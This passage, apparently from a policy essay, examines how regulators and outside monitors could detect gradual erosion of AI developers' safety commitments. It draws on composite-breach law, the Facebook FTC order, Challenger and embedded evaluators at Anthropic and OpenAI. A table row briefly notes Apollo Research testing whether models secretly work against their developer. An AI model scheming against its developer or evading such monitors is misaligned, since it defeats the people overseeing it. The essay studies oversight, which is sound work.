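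Under Article 15, such a breach *occurs* when a state takes the step that, together with the earlier ones, is enough to make the series wrongful. The breach then *extends* back to the first step and lasts as long as the steps continue. Steps taken before the obligation bound the state do not count towards the breach, although they can serve as evidence. If a legislature used this approach with an ordinary time limit, a claim could not expire before the breach was complete, and the claimant could still recover for the whole series.

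The rule covers only composite breaches, which violate an obligation about an overall pattern of conduct. Under *Morgan*, a hostile work environment is similarly one wrong. If a state instead breaks a treaty ten times and each violation is unlawful by itself, it has committed ten breaches.

Investment tribunals have used related reasoning for "creeping expropriation", in which a government takes away an investment's value in stages without formally seizing it. *Siemens v. Argentina* (2007) concerned a contract that a Siemens subsidiary won in 1998 to provide identity cards and an immigration control system. Argentina suspended the work, negotiated over new terms and ended the contract by decree in 2001. The tribunal said that each step in a creeping expropriation must have an adverse effect but need not be significant or illegal by itself. It compared the last step to "the straw that breaks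 the camel's back". If the process stops before that point, there is no expropriation.

The tribunal treated the 2001 decree as the decisive act and awarded Siemens more than $200 million. Siemens gave up the award in 2009, after a bribery scandal involving the contract. The case is also an imperfect example of drift, because cancelling a contract is a much clearer final step than most developers take.

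### Four defensible changes to a safety review

These two international rules suggest different ways to judge a series of safety decisions, though neither applies to AI companies. Suppose a developer has a binding duty to maintain "effective independent review" of its models. It makes four changes, each for a reason a sensible manager could give.

| Date | Change | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | Reviewers get two weeks per model instead of four | Better tools make the work faster |
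| January 2028 | They no longer review models used only inside the company | A reviewer leaked confidential details |
| January 2029 | They report to the head of product instead of the board | The board meets too rarely |
| January 2030 | They can advise against a release but not delay it | A delay cost the company a major customer |

By 2030, the review lasts two weeks and leaves out some of the company's most advanced models, and the head of product can ignore it. Suppose a court decides that the review stopped being effective with the fourth change.

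Whether the changes met the EU's test for a single infringement would depend largely on the company's internal records. An email from 2026 in which executives agreed to weaken the reviewers gradually would be good evidence of a common plan. If four managers had made the decisions separately, a general wish to release models faster would probably be too vague to count as one, just as "distorting competition" was in the choline chloride case. The Commission could still fine the company for continuing conduct from January 2030, because the duty to maintain an effective review is ongoing. But it would struggle to treat the first three changes as part of the infringement.

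Article 15 would require a duty that concerns the review as a whole, but not a plan. "Effective independent review" fits that requirement much better than "four weeks of review". The breach would occur in January 2030 and extend back to January 2027. If a five-year limit ran from the date the breach occurred, a regulator could act until January 2035. The regulator would have longer if the limit ran only from the date the company restored the review.

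Under the reasoning in *Siemens*, a court would examine the effect of each change. If reviewers with better tools could do in two weeks what used to take four, the first change did no harm and the series began in 2028. The four changes together would also have to leave the duty almost worthless. That standard is demanding, and a developer that stopped after the third change might have made its review worse without breaking its duty.

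The composite approach could be unfair to a developer that made an honest decision in 2027 and learned in 2030 that it had become part of a breach. The objection is weaker if the developer knew about the earlier changes each time it made another. But different managers may have made each change, and a company that keeps no record of earlier cuts to its review may not notice how little of it is left. Measure 1.3 of the Code of Practice would help if the yearly assessment compared the review with its original form, not only with the previous year's version.

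## Outside monitors at Facebook and at AI companies

A yearly safety review is more likely to catch a slow decline if someone outside the company does it. American regulators have long required outside checks on some companies, and in late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let independent evaluators work inside their offices. But outsiders can also get used to gradual change, and they can miss it if the company decides what they see.

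### The penny-jar experiments

*When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009) reports four experiments on whether people overlook cheating that grows slowly. In the first, 76 people, mostly students, looked at photographs of a jar holding about $10 in pennies and decided whether to approve someone else's estimate of the amount. To approve an estimate, they had to sign a statement that they honestly believed it was within 10% of the true amount.

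Approvers earned 4% of every estimate they accepted. One time in ten, a computer checked the estimate, and anyone who had approved a bad one lost $5. Someone who knowingly approved a bad estimate of $14 therefore earned 56 cents and lost 50 cents on average. Gino and Bazerman chose these payments to put approvers in the position of an auditor, who has a financial reason to please the client.

Half the participants saw accurate estimates for ten rounds and then six estimates of about $14. For the other half, the estimates rose by about 40 cents a round, passing the 10% limit in the fourth round, until they also reached $14. The table shows how often each group approved the inflated estimates in the final rounds, when both saw the same figures.

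| Experiment | What approvers were paid for | Approval after a gradual rise | Approval after a sudden jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | approving estimates | 52% | 24% |
| 2 | approving estimates | 43% | 12% |
| 3 | approving estimates | 56% | 32% |
| 3 | taking part (fixed fee) | 31% | 16% |
| 4 | judging correctly | 19% | 3% |

At the end of the second experiment, participants also made their own estimates, which averaged $11.14 in the gradual group and $10.23 in the other group. The gradual rise had apparently shifted participants' judgment a little, but many had approved figures well above their own estimates.

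These results are no longer reliable evidence, though they look very relevant to AI monitoring. In February 2025, Bazerman wrote that a direct replication he took part in had not confirmed the results of one of the experiments. He no longer stands by the paper's claims. He also reported that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four experiments and that he never had the raw data. His statement is on Many Co-Authors, a website about the data behind Gino's joint papers. Her co-authors set it up after allegations of fabricated data in some of her papers other than this one, which she denies.

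FORRT's *FLoRA Replication Atlas*, a database of repeated experiments, also lists one failed replication of the paper. One failure does not prove that people notice gradual and sudden cheating equally well. But even a successful replication would have shown only how students judge jars of pennies over a few minutes. A safety evaluator has months and can look up the old figures.

### Challenger and the normalization of deviance

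The sociologist Diane Vaughan found better evidence for a similar idea in NASA's records. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she examined why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986 despite years of damage to the O-rings, the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets. A booster joint failed after an unusually cold night, and all seven people on board died.

The design did not allow for any erosion of the seals. When engineers found some after the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, they studied it, decided it was within a safety margin and continued flying. When later flights caused more damage, the engineers compared it with the damage they had already accepted. According to Vaughan, the engineers repeatedly saw a sign of danger, formally acknowledged the added risk, reviewed the evidence, formally accepted the risk and launched. She called this the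 "normalization of deviance", because each decision turned a departure from the design into the new standard.

Vaughan argued that managers mostly followed NASA's procedures, and she rejected the common explanation that they knowingly broke safety rules to keep to the schedule. An outside monitor who had checked only whether NASA held the required reviews would therefore have approved most of the decisions that led to the accident.

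The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission investigating the accident, compared the damage with the original design instead. Officials had claimed a "safety factor of three" because one seal had eroded only a third of the way to failure. Feynman objected that the seals were not supposed to erode at all, so the damage was a warning and could not show the shuttle was safe.

Vaughan's book is a detailed study of one disaster, so it cannot show how often accepting small departures from a standard ends badly. Engineers also accept many oddities that turn out to be harmless. A monitor has to notice that the standard has changed and then ask whether the reasons were good.

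### Facebook's 20-year order

The US Federal Trade Commission finalised a privacy order against Facebook in August 2012. The commission had accused the company of telling users they could keep information private and then repeatedly sharing it or making it public. The order banned false statements about privacy and required Facebook to get users' consent before overriding their settings. Facebook also had to run a privacy programme, and an independent professional had to assess it after the first six months and then every two years for 20 years. Facebook hired the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) for the assessments.

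PwC approved the programme in each of its first three reports. In the third, which covered February 2015 to February 2017, it concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were "operating with sufficient effectiveness". During that period, in December 2015, The Guardian had reported that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica was using data that an app developer had taken from Facebook users without their knowledge. Facebook later estimated that up to 87 million people were affected.

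In July 2019, the government accused Facebook of violating the order almost from the start. According to the complaint, four months after the order became final, Facebook removed a notice from its main privacy page telling people that apps their friends used could obtain their data. Facebook announced in April 2014 that it would stop this sharing, but continued it with some apps until at least June 2018. It also used phone numbers that people had provided for account security to target advertisements. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion without admitting the allegations. If they are true, Facebook was violating the order during all three periods that PwC assessed.

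The Federal Trade Commission Act counts each day of continuing disobedience to an order as a separate offence. Despite the five-year limit on federal penalties, the government could seek them for every day since July 2014 on which Facebook was still disobeying the order. If removing the notice had counted as a single violation, the limit would have expired in December 2017, 19 months before the government sued.

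A court approved the settlement in April 2020. Under the new order, which also lasts 20 years, the assessor must gather and test evidence independently rather than rely primarily on what managers say. The assessor reports every quarter to a privacy committee of independent directors, and the Commission can remove the assessor. Facebook must review the privacy risks of each new or changed product before launch, and its chief executive must personally certify compliance.

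### Did the assessors fail?

The requirement for independent testing answered a criticism by the lawyer Megan Gray in *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders* (2018). Gray argued that these assessments were much weaker than audits because the company described its own controls and the assessor often relied on management's statements about them. The 2012 order encouraged this by having the assessor certify the controls Facebook had put in place. If Facebook weakened its definition of adequate privacy, PwC could still find that the controls met the weaker definition.

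PwC did notice at least one weakness. The New York Times reported in November 2018 that in its first assessment, PwC had found only "limited evidence" that Facebook checked how some phone makers used the data it shared with them. PwC's overall conclusion was still favourable. The Commission received the full report, but the public version omitted this finding about phone makers.

A defender of the system could say that critics expect too much of an assessor. PwC's job was to judge a programme, and testing every product decision at a company with more than a billion users would have been extremely expensive. The Commission could also have used its own powers to investigate. It generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive practice, so it needed the 2012 order to obtain the $5 billion penalty.

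These are good reasons for having an order, but much weaker reasons for having the assessments. The Commission announced its investigation in March 2018, after newspapers published new details about Cambridge Analytica. By then it had been receiving favourable reports from PwC for five years. Those reports may have made matters worse by giving officials a reason to pay less attention to Facebook.

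Some evidence suggests that the new system works better. In May 2023, the Commission said that the new assessor had found several gaps and weaknesses in the privacy programme of Facebook's parent company, Meta. Meta disputed the Commission's accusations. The comparison with PwC is rough because both the assessor and the rules had changed, but independent testing at least produced findings that the Commission could act on.

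Commissioner Rohit Chopra, who voted against the 2019 settlement, criticized it partly for protecting Facebook too broadly. The settlement resolved all claims that Facebook had violated the 2012 order before 12 June 2019, including claims about violations the Commission had not yet found. It barred those claims more strictly than most time limits would, because even newly discovered evidence could not revive them.

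### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Until recently, outside evaluators usually tested an AI model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught problems like the break-in at Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Evaluators who see only a finished model also learn little about how a company monitors the models it uses internally.

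In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outsiders ongoing access similar to an employee's. Their role would include checking whether the company kept its safety commitments. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started giving this access to a team from METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators received company equipment and workspace.

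OpenAI announced narrower agreements with four organisations on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table compares them with METR's work at Anthropic.

| Assessor | What it examines | Access | Publication and redaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | risks from models, and safety practices | similar to an employee's | METR publishes its conclusions; Anthropic can remove confidential information but cannot veto a report |
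| Apollo Research at OpenAI | whether models secretly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | selected models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers | two public reports; OpenAI may request the removal of confidential evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | what happens inside models during training | embedded researchers analyse the models' internal workings | mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some public findings |
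| METR at OpenAI | misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | versions of the model saved during training, records of its behaviour and monitoring records | METR publishes; OpenAI can remove confidential information and request a delay |
| Transluce at OpenAI | the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | a handful of models, including an unreleased one, and selected tests | Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI can request redactions and bars results on internal-only models |

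METR's work at Anthropic is meant to be ongoing, while some of the OpenAI projects are short. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. It hopes to do a fuller assessment in early 2027 but has not settled the details with OpenAI.

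No law requires either company to host these evaluators, so either could withdraw access or limit an assessment. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides whether to grant each request for more access. In return, Transluce can publish which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. That record would help reveal gradual drift, because readers could see whether OpenAI refused more requests in 2027 than in 2026.

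*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of what Sam Altman promised. On 12 September, Altman pledged to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access, but Transluce says its own access is "not comparable" to that. Mowshowitz accepts that the agreements plausibly satisfy the pledge that AI companies made at the White House in September. OpenAI calls them a first phase, so it is too early to say that it has abandoned Altman's promise. The question in 2027 will be whether observers compare OpenAI's next offer with Altman's September pledge or with the narrower November terms.

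### Can a guest check its host?

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside large banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison because a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors, whereas Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff and is too close to the companies. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff.

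Gyges is right about the legal difference, but legal authority does not guarantee that supervisors will act. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency had examiners inside the American bank Wells Fargo, and in 2010 it asked an executive about 700 complaints that employees were manipulating sales targets. For years afterward, employees continued to open accounts that customers had not requested. In 2017, the agency concluded in its own review that it had not acted promptly or effectively.

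METR has also published findings that were awkward for Anthropic. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same report, Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR had access to the private version, so it could tell readers that the public wording sounded more certain than Anthropic was. Someone with only the published report could not have discovered this.

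METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states, however, that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, say where they depended on redacted evidence, and list the kinds of important evidence it could not discuss.

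This is much better than the public version of PwC's 2013 report, where readers couldn't tell that the warning was missing. But redaction is especially damaging when the problem is gradual, because readers need figures from different years to see a trend. If Anthropic replaced METR in 2028, the new evaluator might have to start without the old figures. Anthropic could reduce this risk by agreeing to keep the unredacted evidence and give it to any successor.

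Monitors also need to measure the same things each time. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that evaluators need repeatable tests as well as access, according to EconoTimes. METR tried a version of this in *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), assessing the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI during the same four weeks. Regular assessments can cover models that a company uses internally for months and never releases.

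In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that it is premature to talk about "verifying" or "auditing" AI safety, because companies do not yet make claims about risk that are clear enough to prove or disprove. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes organising assessments around developers' safety claims, which evaluators would try to verify or falsify. That would push companies to make clearer claims. Cotra's objection is persuasive for a claim such as "this model will not deceive us", which nobody yet knows how to test well, but monitors could start with promises it does not apply to, such as testing for 12 weeks or publishing a report by a certain date.

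### The shrinking tests, compared in different ways

Suppose a monitor sees the length of every test at the hypothetical developer that cut its testing from 12 weeks to 2. The monitor investigates any gap of more than two weeks, because smaller gaps often have innocent explanations.

| Release | Weeks tested | Shortfall against the previous release | Shortfall against the 12 weeks promised | Running total |
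|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | 12 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 July 2027 | 11 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 January 2028 | 10 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 July 2028 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 January 2029 | 6 | 2 | 6 | 9 |
| 1 July 2029 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 16 |
| 1 January 2030 | 2 | 2 | 10 | 25 |

A monitor who compares each release with the previous one never investigates, because testing never falls by more than two weeks at a time. If the monitor compares each release with the original promise instead, the 8-week test triggers an investigation on 1 July 2028. If a regulator had a two-year time limit and was told promptly, it would still have almost a year to sue over the first short test.

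Measuring the change as a percentage helps a little. If the monitor investigates any fall of more than 30%, comparing each release with the previous one triggers an investigation on 1 July 2029, when testing drops from six weeks to four. But comparing each release with the promise triggers one a year earlier.

The fixed comparison also misses small violations that stay constant. A developer that tested every model for exactly 10 weeks would break its promise each time but never exceed the two-week allowance. Factories detect small, persistent faults like this with the cumulative sum, a method the statistician Ewan Page published in 1954. The monitor subtracts a small amount from each shortfall, adds up the results, and investigates when the total gets too large. The last column of the table shows this total with one week subtracted per release. The total never falls below zero, so a developer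 cannot save up credit by testing one model for longer. If the monitor investigates when the total exceeds two weeks, it catches the shrinking tests on 1 July 2028 and the constant 10-week tests at the third release.

None of these methods can show whether a shorter test was worse. If better tools justify a shorter test, the monitor can accept it as the new standard, but only after checking the evidence and recording the date and reason. Otherwise, the monitor would repeat what the shuttle engineers did. Keeping the original figure in every later report would let a new monitor see the total change in the standard.

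The arithmetic also works only for things a monitor can count. To check a promise of "effective independent review", a monitor could keep a few cases from the first year and ask each year whether the current reviewers would have caught the same problems. This takes more work than counting weeks, but it would detect a decline even if the company had never shortened the review.

### When a monitor knows and the regulator does not

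A monitor may discover a violation years before a regulator hears of it. If the regulator's time limit starts at discovery, a court would have to decide whether the monitor's knowledge counts. Suppose a monitor inside the invented company learns of the first three short tests on 1 August 2028. On 1 October, it publishes a report that testing "fell short of the company's commitment", with the number of weeks redacted. The regulator has a two-year limit and gets the figures on 1 March 2031.

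| What starts the time limit | Last day to sue over the first three short tests |
|---|---|
| The monitor learns the facts | 1 August 2030 |
| A diligent regulator could have obtained the figures, three months after the public report | 1 January 2031 |
| The regulator receives the figures | 1 March 2033 |

The first rule would be unfair to the regulator. Courts often assume that a person knows what their agent knows, but METR and Transluce do not work for any government, and confidentiality terms may stop them from sharing what they learn. A developer could admit a violation to an evaluator it had chosen, redact the details and wait for the time limit to pass.

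The argument for letting the public report start the time limit is stronger, at least if the report is as specific as this one and the regulator can demand the company's records. A favourable report should never start the time limit, even if later evidence shows that the monitor overlooked a violation.

The third rule is the simplest to apply, but a developer could complain that it had been open with its monitor for years without gaining any certainty. It can get that certainty by sending the monitor's unredacted finding to the regulator. Agencies routinely handle trade secrets, so commercial confidentiality is a weak reason not to send it. In this example, if the developer had sent the finding on 1 August 2028, the regulator would have had until 1 August 2030.

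A legislature could go further and require the monitors themselves to report violations to the regulator. As long as embedded assessments are voluntary, this duty might lead companies to offer less access or choose less inquisitive evaluators. The 2020 Facebook order avoids this problem because the company cannot opt out of having an assessor. A duty to report would therefore work best if the law also required AI companies to admit monitors.

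A monitor's findings can affect a developer's liability even if the monitor doesn't report them to a regulator. Transluce will give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If an evaluator told that committee about a broken commitment and OpenAI changed nothing, the company could no longer say that its directors were unaware. Under the EU's rules, a fine requires intent or negligence, so a dated warning could be the most important document in the case.
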